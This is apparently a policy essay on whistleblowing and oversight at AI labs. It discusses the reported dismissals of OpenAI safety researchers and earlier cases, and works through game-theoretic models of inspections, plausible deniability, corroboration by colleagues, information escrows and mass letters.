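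Each also gave an account on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company cited the executive's email as its reason for dismissing her. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

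OpenAI rejected this. It gave reporters an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three for their contributions to safety and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. On 9 October the company said publicly that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies it meant and how it protects staff who raise concerns.

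The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account of the investigation on 22 October. It reported that in September OpenAI's security staff had called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. Some of the three had set their messages to him to disappear. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

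People who care about security often use disappearing messages routinely, so their use doesn't necessarily indicate concealment. It would count for more against the researchers if OpenAI had clearly told staff not to use such messages for work. Deletion also deprives both sides of evidence that might have proved a breach or cleared the researchers. The letter, which came out two weeks before this report, doesn't mention Signal.

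CNBC noted that all three had posted on X in September in favour of slowing frontier development or about other safety concerns. These posts are a weak explanation for why OpenAI dismissed these three in particular, since 394 of its employees signed a petition on slowing AI development, which popularised Wang's term "pacing". Their close contact with outside safety groups is a better explanation, but it fits both accounts. OpenAI would have had the most to investigate in this contact if it was looking for a leak, and would have wanted to stop it if it was tired of outside scrutiny.

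OpenAI's reference to "clear policies" is harder to accept as it stands, because Korbak and colleagues say that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could answer this by publishing the relevant rule and its date, unless the rule itself is sensitive. The policies may also have been clear on Signal or on email access but unclear on METR, in which case both statements would be partly true.

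### The claim of a chilling effect

The three researchers say the dismissals, and what OpenAI told staff and the public about them, have made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that were normal a week earlier. They argue that if conduct that was acceptable last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." This matches the model of vague rules, in which even modest doubt about the limit makes careful people hold back.

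The letter is limited evidence of what OpenAI's staff feel. Its writers know many people at the company, but they have a stake in the claim and don't describe any dropped projects or withheld reports. Such examples would be scarce even if the chilling effect were real, though, because people who are afraid to speak rarely say so.

A lab can discourage disclosure without dismissing anyone. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier complaint by Kokotajlo, who described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. He blamed the growing influence of the communications and lobbying departments over what researchers could publish.

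The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to place independent auditors inside the company. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict METR's access. In its memo, OpenAI agreed with their recommendations, and in October it said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, without giving a date. Staff will be able to judge the promise by how freely they may talk to these assessors. If every conversation needs a lawyer's approval, the assessors may not learn what worries staff.

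### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its team for controlling very advanced AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who researched AI reasoning and had also spent time on safety. Woo and Palazzolo reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, relying on a person with knowledge of the situation, but could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked.

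Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he also attributed his dismissal to a memo criticising OpenAI's security, which he had sent to board members after a serious security incident. He said the human resources department gave him a formal warning for sending it, and that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired instead of warned. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

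If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, both explanations are partly right, because he broke a rule as the company read it but his criticism determined the penalty. Factional rivalry is a third possible motive. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* places the dismissals in the aftermath of that power struggle. Observers who consider only leaks and safety concerns could mistake a factional dispute for a dispute about one of those.

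OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 in a case that didn't involve a leak. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

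The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because a safety executive's job is to object to products and almost any dismissal of one will follow an objection. An employer also has good reason to keep a discrimination complaint confidential, since the details could identify the person who made it. Outsiders are therefore even less able to judge this dismissal than the other two cases, and they shouldn't count it as a confirmed example of retaliation or misconduct.

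### What evidence would separate a breach from a pretext

A written rule that predates the conduct is the simplest evidence a company can offer for a dismissal. Suppose the chance of a real breach starts at 50%, as in the Bayes example, and a company with a genuine case publishes the rule and the essential facts 40% of the time. Otherwise it stays silent because of privacy, legal risk or the need to protect the secret. A company with a pretext can produce something equally convincing only 10% of the time. Publication then raises the chance of a real breach to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%, while silence lowers it only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%. OpenAI's refusal to give details therefore counts only slightly against it.

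Even an old and clear rule can serve as a pretext if the company enforces it only against critics, so it also matters how the company treated other employees who did similar things. Suppose 40 employees, ten of them known critics, discussed work with outsiders on Signal, and the company dismissed three, all critics. If it had chosen the three at random, the chance that all would be critics is about 1.2%. The company might reply that these three shared more sensitive material than the rest. Checking this would require comparing what each person sent, which isn't possible for messages that have disappeared.

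In the 2024 case, it would help to know whether Izmailov had criticised OpenAI. If he hadn't, and his conduct was much like Aschenbrenner's, the fact that both received the same penalty would support the company's account.

Outsiders can't make these comparisons without personnel files and confidential messages. An independent reviewer could read them and publish only whether the rule existed at the time, whether others broke it without losing their jobs, and whether the managers who made the decision had discussed the employee's criticism. The reviewer could also check whether the investigation began before the criticism and whether the employee had a chance to answer every charge. Korbak and colleagues say they had no chance to answer the charge over the board-level memo.

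The reliability of a review depends largely on who conducts it. A reviewer who depends on the company for future work might confirm 95% of real breaches but also accept 60% of pretexts. A finding for the company would raise the chance of a real breach from 50% to only 61%. If a more independent reviewer confirmed 90% of real breaches and accepted 15% of pretexts, the same finding would raise it to 86%. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review of the 2026 dismissals.

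## Why an overseer should not act only on tips

An employee who doesn't trust the lab's managers can take a concern to a regulator in confidence. But if the regulator inspects the lab a week later, the managers can guess that somebody talked. If only three people knew about the problem, the managers have only those three to suspect. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) works out how an overseer should deal with this. The paper, published in its final form as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), is about corruption, but an AI lab can identify a source in the same way.

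Stronger promises of anonymity may not help much. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (revised version, November 2014) cites two studies in which people were no more willing to report through channels with better safeguards. It attributes this to the fact that few people usually know about the misconduct. When a police officer breaks the rules on patrol, for example, the only witness may be the officer's partner.

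### A threat that the lab never has to carry out

The model has an overseer, an organisation that may misbehave and a witness who knows whether it does. For AI, the organisation is a lab and the witness is an employee. They act in this order:

1. The overseer commits to two inspection rates, σ₀ if the employee doesn't complain and σ₁ if the employee does.
2. The lab decides whether to misbehave, and privately warns the employee how much harm it will do them if an inspection takes place.
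3. The employee decides whether to complain. The overseer can't verify the complaint.
4. The overseer inspects or doesn't. The lab sees only whether an inspection happens, and retaliates as it threatened.

The overseer can announce its policy publicly, but a lab that published its threat would incriminate itself.

Suppose misconduct adds 3 to the lab's payoff. An inspection subtracts 10 if the lab has misbehaved and nothing if it hasn't. The employee wants the misconduct to stop, so an inspection is worth v₁ = 6 to them if they complained and v₀ = 2 if they kept quiet.

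If the overseer inspects after every tip and at no other time, the lab knows from any inspection that the employee spoke. It can then keep the employee quiet by threatening a harm slightly greater than 6. No inspection follows, so an outsider can't tell this lab from a well-run one. The lab gains 3 from its misconduct without taking the loss that retaliation would bring.

### How much retaliation it takes to silence a witness

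Now suppose the overseer sometimes inspects without a tip. Let r be the harm that the lab threatens to do after any inspection. The employee complains if

σ₁(v₁ − r) ≥ σ₀(v₀ − r).

Collecting the terms in r gives

(σ₁ − σ₀)r ≤ σ₁v₁ − σ₀v₀.

Dividing by σ₀ and writing λ for the ratio σ₁/σ₀, the most retaliation that the employee will put up with is

r = (λv₁ − v₀) / (λ − 1).

A lab that wants an employee to stay silent has to threaten more than this. The ratio λ measures how much an inspection reveals about whether the employee spoke, and the necessary threat grows without limit as λ falls towards 1.

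With rates of 0.2 and 0.5, λ is 2.5 and r is (15 − 2)/1.5, or about 8.7. The lab also has to carry out the threat after routine inspections, when the employee has in fact kept quiet. Suppose retaliation costs the lab as much as it hurts the employee. Misconduct with a silenced employee is then worth

3 − 0.2 × (10 + 8.7) ≈ −0.7.

If the lab lets the employee complain, it earns 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2 from misconduct and 0 from behaving well, so it behaves well. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

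| Inspection rate without a tip | Rate after a tip | Threat needed for silence | Value of misconduct, employee silenced | Value of misconduct, employee complains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 6.0 | 3.0 | −7.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.4 | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| 20% | 50% | 8.7 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| 15% | 30% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 18% | 100% | 6.9 | 0.0 | −7.0 |

A few inspections make little difference, as the 5% row shows. Once a policy works, the lab behaves and nobody complains, so the overseer mostly inspects at the rate σ₀. The policy that deters misconduct with the fewest inspections has a rate of 15% without a tip and 30% with one. An overseer that ignored tips would have to inspect 30% of the time, so using the employee's information halves the number of inspections.

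An overseer that ignores 70% of tips can make fewer routine inspections, because each inspection then reveals less about whether someone sent a tip. But the reduction is small here, since an overseer that acts on every tip needs a routine inspection rate of only 18%. For AI labs the extra inspections are probably worthwhile, because no regulator could easily defend having ignored a warning about a dangerous model. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also suggest that a government may prefer to act on every tip so that nobody can suspect it of protecting wrongdoers.

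Some employees would lose from an inspection even without retaliation, for instance because it would reduce the value of their shares. If v₁ = −1 and v₀ = −2, the formula gives a negative number at λ = 2.5, so the employee stays silent even without a threat. This employee will complain only if λ is below 2.

### What the number of complaints reveals

An overseer that receives no complaints may be overseeing a safe lab or one whose staff are afraid to report problems. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that if the overseer doesn't know what labs and witnesses stand to gain, any level of complaints under a single inspection policy is consistent with any amount of misconduct, from none to universal. They mention an early study of eBay, which found that 99.1% of feedback was positive, and attribute this to users' fear of retaliation.

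The overseer can learn more from changes in complaints by following the paper's rule of thumb. It first brings the two rates close enough together for witnesses to start complaining, then raises both in the same proportion until complaints fall.

Suppose the overseer starts with rates of 10% and 18%. The lab would need a threat of 11 to silence the employee, and misconduct would then be worth 0.9 to the lab. Misconduct is worth 1.2 if the lab lets the employee complain, so the lab misbehaves and the overseer gets a complaint. The overseer then raises both rates by 70%, to 17% and 30.6%. Misconduct now leaves the lab worse off whether or not it silences the employee, so the lab stops misbehaving and the complaints stop.

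With λ fixed, a lab that hasn't changed its conduct has no reason to change whom it silences, so any change in complaints must come from labs that have changed their conduct. If complaints about 100 organisations fall from 30 to 18, at least 12 of those organisations have stopped misbehaving. The overseer still doesn't know how many others misbehave. There are too few frontier labs for such counts to mean much, so an overseer would have to compare teams or projects within them.

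Raising only the routine inspection rate can lead an honest lab to misbehave. Suppose even an honest lab loses 4 from an inspection, in staff time and exposed secrets. With a routine rate of 19% and a rate of 38% after a tip, the lab expects to lose 0.76 if it is honest and 0.80 if it misbehaves and the employee reports it, so it stays honest. If the overseer raises only the routine rate, to 25%, the expected loss from honesty rises to 1.00 while the loss from reported misconduct stays at 0.80, so the lab misbehaves. Raising both rates, to 25% and 50%, keeps the lab honest because the expected loss from reported misconduct rises to 2.

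### Malicious reports

Protecting honest witnesses also protects people who complain about a well-behaved lab out of spite or rivalry. Chassang and Padró i Miquel allow for such complainants in the general version of their model. The conclusion about the 12 organisations holds however many such complainants there are, because it depends only on how complaints change.

The overseer can also estimate how common malicious witnesses are by raising σ₁ and leaving σ₀ alone. This gives an honest employee who has kept quiet out of fear no reason to complain, because the harm from retaliation after an inspection would still outweigh the inspection's value to them. Anyone who starts complaining before labs have had time to adjust must therefore want an honest lab to be inspected. If the share of witnesses who complain rises from 10% to 13%, at least 3% of witnesses are malicious. The test assumes that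 the inspection leaks nothing about who complained.

A policy that responds less to tips also limits the damage from false reports. If the overseer inspects 15% of the time without a tip and 30% of the time with one, a false report raises an honest lab's chance of an inspection by 15 percentage points. With rates of 18% and 100%, it raises that chance by 82 points, which is a real disadvantage of acting on every tip. But an honest lab mostly loses time, since being inspected does not mean being found guilty.

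### Does deniability bring out more reports?

The best evidence comes from *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 2,245 workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh by phone about harassment by their supervisors. For a random group of workers, the survey automatically recorded some answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, so a supervisor who saw a complaint couldn't be sure that the worker had made it. Compared with asking directly, this raised reports of threats by 45%, of sexual harassment by 271% and of physical harassment by 290%, from a base of only about 1.5% of workers. The low number of complaints under direct questioning had greatly understated how common harassment was.

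An older technique asks respondents to roll a die in private and answer "yes" on certain numbers. Frightened people often ignore the instruction and answer "no", which removes the protection for everyone else. The Bangladeshi survey avoided this because respondents didn't control the random answers.

An overseer could survey a lab's staff in the same way. If the system turns 20% of answers into complaints at random and 28% of the recorded answers are complaints, the true share is (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80 = 10%. With 3,000 respondents, the standard error is about one percentage point. That is accurate enough to measure a general fear of reporting, but not to detect a failed test that only four people know about.

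The evidence on inspections themselves is weaker. Until 2004 the British panel that reviewed company accounts investigated only after complaints, and received about four a year. It then began to review between 180 and 270 companies a year on its own initiative, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that auditors became willing to report their clients once an investigation no longer exposed them as the source of a complaint. They call this an anecdote, because European accounting rules were changing at the same time.

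Brazil's government chose municipalities for anti-corruption audits by lottery, which makes the effect of an audit easier to isolate. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Muço (2019) found that after the government announced an audit, the likelihood of a complaint from that municipality was three to four times its earlier average. The increase was larger where the audits uncovered more corruption. Residents may have complained more because they felt safer, or because they thought somebody would finally listen. Muço also considers whether opponents of the mayor filed malicious complaints. The audits seem to have deterred corruption too. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, municipalities with a previous audit had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption.

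### Hiding a tip in routine oversight of AI labs

Routine inspections do little to protect an employee who sends a tip if the inspector goes straight to the file it mentioned. Suppose a lab keeps 40 sets of test logs and the overseer routinely requests ten at random, so that any given set has a 25% chance of being requested. If a tip makes the overseer certain to request the set it describes, λ for that set is 1/0.25 = 4, however often inspectors visit the lab. If the overseer routinely requested 20 sets, λ would fall to 2. Broad requests, such as for all the safety tests on a model from the past six months, protect the source better than precise ones.

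Delay helps in a similar way. Suppose a lab has a 5% chance of a routine inspection each week. If the overseer always arrives in the week after a tip, λ is 20. If it instead picks a random week from the next ten, the lab is certain to be inspected in those ten weeks after a tip, compared with a 40% chance of a routine inspection over the same period, so λ falls to 2.5.

The overseer also needs a reason for the inspection that doesn't depend on the tip. Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026), in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*, illustrate this with the businesswoman Martha Stewart, who sold all her ImClone shares shortly before bad news about the company. She said she had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. That would have explained the sale without a private tip, but the SEC said the agreement was fabricated. The paper shows that a secret message can strengthen or soften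 a response that public information already justifies, but can't justify the opposite response. An overseer could therefore publish its grounds for inspection in advance, such as any major release or reported incident. A tip could then turn a light review into a thorough one.

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026), written with AI developers in mind, considers an auditor who must choose which organisation to audit next. Its standard for sufficient deniability limits how much the audits can improve a lab's chance of correctly guessing whether somebody filed a particular report.

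Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points and there are five labs. An auditor might pick a lab at random most of the time and otherwise pick the one with the most reports. To meet the limit, the auditor could choose the most-reported lab at most 30% of the time, compared with 20% if every pick were random. Richter and Kusner propose adding random noise to each lab's running total of reports and auditing the lab with the highest noisy total. The noise hides any single report but not a large number of them. But for a series of 20 audits under the same limit, their formula requires noise with a standard deviation of more than five reports, so the method would do little for a lab that generates two tips a year.

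An overseer can probably accept a looser standard. Rates of 20% and 50% raise the lab's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 65%, but they still deter misconduct in the worked example because the lab no longer gains from silencing the employee.

### Costs, cheap retaliation and emergencies

The worked example assumes that retaliation harms the lab as much as it harms the employee. But a lab may lose almost nothing by denying someone a promotion. If retaliation harms the lab only a tenth as much, then at rates of 20% and 50% silenced misconduct is worth 3 − 0.2 × 10.87, or about 0.8, and the policy fails. With λ still at 2.5, the overseer would need a routine rate of about 28%, compared with 16% under the original assumption. Penalties for retaliation can therefore reduce the number of inspections an overseer needs.

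Inspections require skilled people and expose a lab's secrets to more outsiders. An overseer short of money will be tempted to cut inspections that weren't prompted by tips, particularly if they keep finding nothing. Once labs notice, they can again use inspections to identify who sent a tip, and staff will stop sending tips. To make its commitment to inspections without tips believable, an overseer could have an independent body check its records each year to confirm that it kept to its announced rates.

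An overseer can't always wait ten weeks for a convenient inspection date. If an employee reports that tomorrow a lab will release a model that helps people make biological weapons, the overseer should act today, even if this exposes the employee. Exposing one source and discouraging later tips would do much less harm than the release. Deniability can't protect the employee in such a case, so any protection has to come from the law.

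Because there are only a few frontier labs, an overseer can sometimes act at once and still hide the source by sending all of them the same urgent request on the same day. Suppose there are five labs and each has a 10% chance of producing an urgent tip in a given quarter. A lab whose own staff kept quiet has a 34% chance of receiving the request because of a tip about one of the other four, so λ is about 2.9. This takes five times the work, and it doesn't hide the source if the request describes something that only one lab has built.

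## Why colleagues do or do not back a report

The model of inspections had only one witness. Often several people at a lab see the same problem, and a report's chance of success then depends on whether the others confirm it. Suppose managers think a lone report has a 30% chance of being genuine. Suppose also that each colleague who knows the work independently confirms a genuine report 60% of the time and a mistaken or malicious one 10% of the time. Each confirmation then multiplies the odds that the report is genuine by six, so the first raises the probability to 72% and a second raises it to 94%.

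Managers can dismiss one person's report as a misunderstanding or a grudge, but it is harder to dismiss a report that four people back. Each witness therefore has a reason to let someone else go first. If they all wait, nobody reports, even though each would have spoken if the others had.

### What colleagues risk by testifying

Ercole's model of British hospitals, published in July 2026, focuses on the colleagues who must choose whether to back a report, ignore it or work against it. About once a decade for thirty years, a public inquiry into the National Health Service (NHS) has found that managers dismissed warnings and punished the people who gave them. Reforms mostly tried to protect whistleblowers. Ercole argues that their colleagues decide most cases and that the reforms overlooked them.

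In each period of the game, an employee sees a problem and decides whether to report it. Each colleague has a slightly different impression of how serious the problem is, and chooses whether to support the report without knowing what the others will do. Managers see what share of colleagues support the report, then either validate it (accept it and act on it) or decline it.

Colleagues who support a report have to give evidence, and investigators may then ask about their own work. At an AI lab, an engineer who confirms that a safety test was faulty might have to explain why she approved its results. A colleague can therefore believe a report and still keep quiet, so managers who want to suppress it may not need to ask anyone to stay silent.

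Ercole's equation 12 gives the severity, θ*, at which colleagues start to speak:

θ* = [k + φH + D × s*/(1 − s*)] / B.

Here k is the time and trouble of testifying. H is the harm that full scrutiny would do to a witness, and φ is the share of that scrutiny, from 0 to 1, that falls on the witness personally. Managers act only if at least a share s* of colleagues support the report. B converts the severity of a problem into the credit a witness gets for having backed a validated report. D is the advantage of having kept quiet when managers decline one:

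D = k + R + b − X,

where R is the damage to a witness's reputation from backing a failed report, b is the managers' reward for silence, and X is the expected penalty if the problem later comes to light.

A colleague exactly at the cut-off can't tell how many others find the problem more serious, so every level of support from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The chance that support reaches s* is then 1 − s*. Testifying and silence are equally attractive when

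(1 − s*)(Bθ* − k − φH) − s*(k + R) = s*(b − X).

Moving s*(k + R) to the right-hand side turns that side into s*D, and solving for θ* gives the formula.

Suppose B = 1, k = 1, φ = 0.5, H = 8, s* = 0.5, R = 2, b = 2 and X = 1. Then D = 4 and colleagues speak about problems of severity 9 or more. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Change | k + φH + D × s*/(1 − s*) | Severity at which colleagues speak |
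|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 4 + 4 | 9 |
| Managers double the reward for silence | 1 + 4 + 6 | 11 |
| Managers require 75% support instead of 50% | 1 + 4 + 12 | 17 |
| The expected penalty for silence rises from 1 to 3 | 1 + 4 + 2 | 7 |
| Witnesses no longer risk scrutiny of their own work | 1 + 0 + 4 | 5 |
| The law protects the original reporter better | 1 + 4 + 4 | 9 |

Managers who demand more corroboration before they act can get much less of it, because each colleague becomes less confident that enough others will speak.

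### Why protecting the reporter may not be enough

The last row of the table is Ercole's main criticism of existing policy. The punishment of the reporter appears nowhere in the formula, so reducing it doesn't make colleagues any braver. It affects only the first decision, whether to report at all. An employee reports if the chance of validation exceeds

(P + c) / (G + P),

where P is the punishment if managers decline the report, c is the cost of making it and G is the benefit if they validate it. With G = 10, c = 1 and P = 20, the employee needs a 70% chance of success. If a new law cuts P to 2, a 25% chance is enough.

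Suppose an employee sees a problem of severity 7 and thinks a report has a 30% chance of success. Because of the law, she now reports it. But her colleagues don't speak about problems below severity 9, so managers decline the report. The number of reports rises, but managers validate no more of them than before. Ercole would therefore judge a policy by how many reports managers validate.

The argument depends on the employee being too optimistic. In the model, someone who knew that their report would fail would stay silent even with complete protection, because reporting would still reduce their payoff by c. Protection would also raise the number of validated reports if fear had kept employees quiet about problems above 9. A law that also protected supporting witnesses could lower R and therefore the cut-off. So the model is a stronger argument for protecting others besides the first reporter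 than it is against protection itself.

The threat of punishment deters managers from ignoring reports only in proportion to the chance that someone will discover what they ignored. That chance is small in the secretive organisations where the threat is most needed.

New managers can make things worse even if they are honest. The files they inherit list old reports as "unsubstantiated", with no record of whether anyone investigated. Suppose a new manager thinks it equally likely that 80% or 30% of her staff's reports are genuine, and believes that her predecessors investigated half of all reports. Each unsubstantiated entry then multiplies the odds in favour of the better staff by

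(1 − 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.71.

After five such entries, her probability of having the better staff falls from 50% to 15%, and the share of future reports she expects to be genuine falls from 55% to 37%. But her predecessors may have ignored all five. A manager who had stayed in the job would know this and learn nothing from the entries. Her mistake is worse if she trusts her predecessors. If she believed they had investigated 90% of reports, two entries would lower her probability of having the better staff to 13%.

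### Amnesty, published outcomes and prompt inquiries

Ercole's first remedy is an amnesty for colleagues who voluntarily support a report. In the example, it removes φH and lowers the cut-off from 9 to 5. Competition authorities similarly grant immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to cooperate. A general amnesty would also reward witnesses who helped cause the problem, so a lab would have to decide how to treat them. In a milder version, investigators could establish whether a fault is individual or widespread before taking testimony, and keep a witness's evidence separate from questions about the witness's conduct. If this cut φ from 0.5 to 0.2, the cut-off would fall to 6.6.

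An amnesty may achieve little by itself. The employee who saw the severity-7 problem would have her colleagues' support, but she might not know that they had changed their minds, and without better protection she would still need a 70% chance of success to report it. With both an amnesty and better protection, she reports the problem and managers validate her report. Ercole argues that the NHS has several such obstacles, which would explain why decades of reforms aimed mostly at one of them achieved so little.

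The second remedy is to publish, for each named hospital trust, how managers dealt with every report and what happened afterwards. If a patient later suffers the harm that an "unsubstantiated" report had predicted, the next manager can see that her predecessor was wrong. Publication also makes colleagues who kept quiet more likely to be exposed, which raises X. Anonymous national totals have neither effect. AI labs could publish the same information, although in a small team the details might identify the reporter.

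Colleagues sometimes go beyond silence and build a case against the reporter through complaints or negative performance reviews. These leave a record, so they are easier to deter than silence. Suppose joining such a campaign is worth 2 more to a colleague than keeping quiet, but being discovered would leave its members 10 worse off than silence. Then a 20% chance of discovery, after allowing for delay, is enough to deter them, even if they are certain the campaign will succeed.

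A secret agreement is harder to deter. An employment tribunal found that the chairman and three directors of the trust behind the Countess of Chester Hospital had conspired to remove a chief executive who had made protected disclosures, and had deleted messages. If each of four conspirators has a 10% chance of confessing, there is a 66% chance that none of them will confess. If leniency raises each conspirator's chance of confessing to 30%, the chance that none will confess falls to 24%.

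Ercole wants a suspected conspiracy investigated separately, without waiting for the outcome of the original report. Delay lets the harm continue, adds misleading entries to the file and leaves the conspirators free to do the same to the next reporter. A confirmed conspiracy is also evidence that the report was genuine, since people seldom take such risks to suppress a weak complaint.

The evidence for the model is thin. Ercole had no usable data to estimate its parameters and describes its application to the NHS as a plausibility argument. The model is best read as an explanation of why a lab with a hotline and legal protection might still receive few corroborated reports.

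### When severe punishment makes accusations worthless

Overseers might hope that several weak accusations will add up to a strong case. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021), a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty of each of two unrelated offences. If conviction requires 90% certainty, a judge who considers each charge separately acquits on both. But the chance that the defendant committed at least one offence is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%, so a judge who pooled the charges would convict.

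Pooling accusations changes how offenders and witnesses behave. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) prove that pooled accusations become almost uninformative if the punishment is severe enough.

To apply this argument to a lab, suppose the lab can cheat on two safety tests, each with its own witness. A regulator will close the lab if it is sure enough that the lab cheated at least once. Witnesses sometimes accuse out of spite, so the regulator acts only if both accuse. The lab would lose much more from closure than it would gain from cheating, so it cheats on one test at most.

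Suppose a lab cheats on each of two tests 30% of the time but never on both, and each test has one witness. Witnesses who saw cheating accuse the lab 40% of the time, and those who saw none do so 5% of the time. A witness who saw cheating knows that the other saw none, and so expects only a 5% chance of a second accusation. A witness who saw none thinks there is a 43% chance that the other saw cheating, and so expects a 20% chance of a second accusation. An honest accuser is therefore more likely than a false one to be the only accuser and suffer retaliation. This makes honest witnesses more reluctant to accuse the lab and false accusers bolder, so an accusation becomes weaker evidence of cheating. As the punishment for cheating grows without limit, the probability that the lab cheats approaches the certainty the regulator requires before acting, so a regulator that requires 80% certainty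 would face a lab that cheats about 80% of the time.

The result needs several conditions:

- The punishment is very large compared with the gain from an offence.
- There are at least two potential witnesses, and each sees a different offence.
- The overseer judges the total probability of guilt and has only testimony to go on.
- Accusing costs a witness more if the accused escapes punishment.
- Some witnesses have private reasons to accuse, and compulsive offenders are rare.

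With a single witness the result reverses, and severe punishment makes the report very informative and offences very rare.

AI labs meet these conditions only in part. A fine isn't severe in this sense if it is small compared with the revenue from a new model. If several engineers saw the same failed test, each has good reason to expect the others to confirm it. An overseer can also settle some disputes from test logs, without testimony. The danger is greatest for an overseer that collects vague complaints about unrelated matters and then imposes one enormous penalty.

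An overseer facing two charges against a lab could judge each separately. The chance of conviction then rises in proportion to the number of accusations, and witnesses no longer need to guess what others will do. The drawback is that the lab may commit both offences. In Pei and Strulovici's 2021 paper, whether this rule is better than requiring both accusations for a conviction depends on how often witnesses accuse falsely, measured by an index, R, that rises as false accusers become rarer. If the overseer accepts that one conviction in five will be wrongful, judging the charges separately is better when R is above 3. At R = 5, it leads to about 0.65 offences on average, compared with 0.8 when conviction requires both accusations.

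The earlier paper considers other remedies. A smaller punishment can make accusations more credible. Rewarding someone who accuses alone can do the same, but it costs money and tempts the parties to collude.

### Holding a report until another matches it

An information escrow addresses the fear of being the first to report. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose letting a victim of harassment leave an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who keeps it private until a set number of others have been received against the same person, then forwards it. Depositors don't know whether they are the first and can't simply copy an earlier accusation, so similar details in two allegations make both more believable.

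Ayres and Unkovic simulated an escrow for students whom a professor had harassed. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly without an escrow, and that 15% of those who would have kept quiet would use one. With a trigger of two allegations, the share of harassing professors who faced an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. About three-quarters of deposits went unmatched. With a trigger of three, 97% did, and fewer professors faced investigation than without an escrow. The assumptions came from informal guesses by professors and students, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict its effect.

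An escrow can also do harm. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain openly, the escrow slightly reduced investigations, because some victims deposited complaints they would otherwise have made directly. It also helped professors who had harassed only one student. Ayres and Unkovic therefore recommend an escrow where people report too little and more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing, and they would let depositors complain directly at any time.

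Both conditions matter at a lab. Suppose four people know of a problem, and each has a 3% chance of reporting it openly or a 20% chance of depositing a report in escrow. Replacing open reports with deposits would raise the chance that anyone outside the escrow learns of the problem from 11% to 18%. With only two witnesses, that chance would fall from 6% to 4%.

The same weakness limits how well an escrow solves the problem that Pei and Strulovici describe. An escrow removes the penalty for accusing alone, because the lab never learns of an unmatched deposit. But if a lab cheats only once, in front of one person, that person's deposit is never matched and so is never released.

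Reports from AI lab staff are harder to match than allegations of harassment. An escrow for students' harassment allegations can compare the names of the accused, but two engineers may describe the same flaw differently or blame different managers. The intermediary would need technical knowledge and permission to see confidential information. Delay is also more dangerous, because a warning about next week's release is little use if the matching report arrives next month.

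### Pacing the Frontier

The more people sign a mass letter, the safer each signer is. Suppose a lab would dismiss at most five signers because losing more would damage its own work too much. If each dismissed signer would lose 100, as in the earlier examples, and the lab chose at random, each of N signers would have an expected loss of 500/N. Someone who values signing at 5 would then sign only if there were more than 100 names. But one more name on a long list may change little, and someone who therefore values signing at only 1 would want more than 500. Organisers can get around this by collecting names privately and publishing them together, although a lab could still single out the organisers.

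"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026 and had 1,134 signatories by that evening, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

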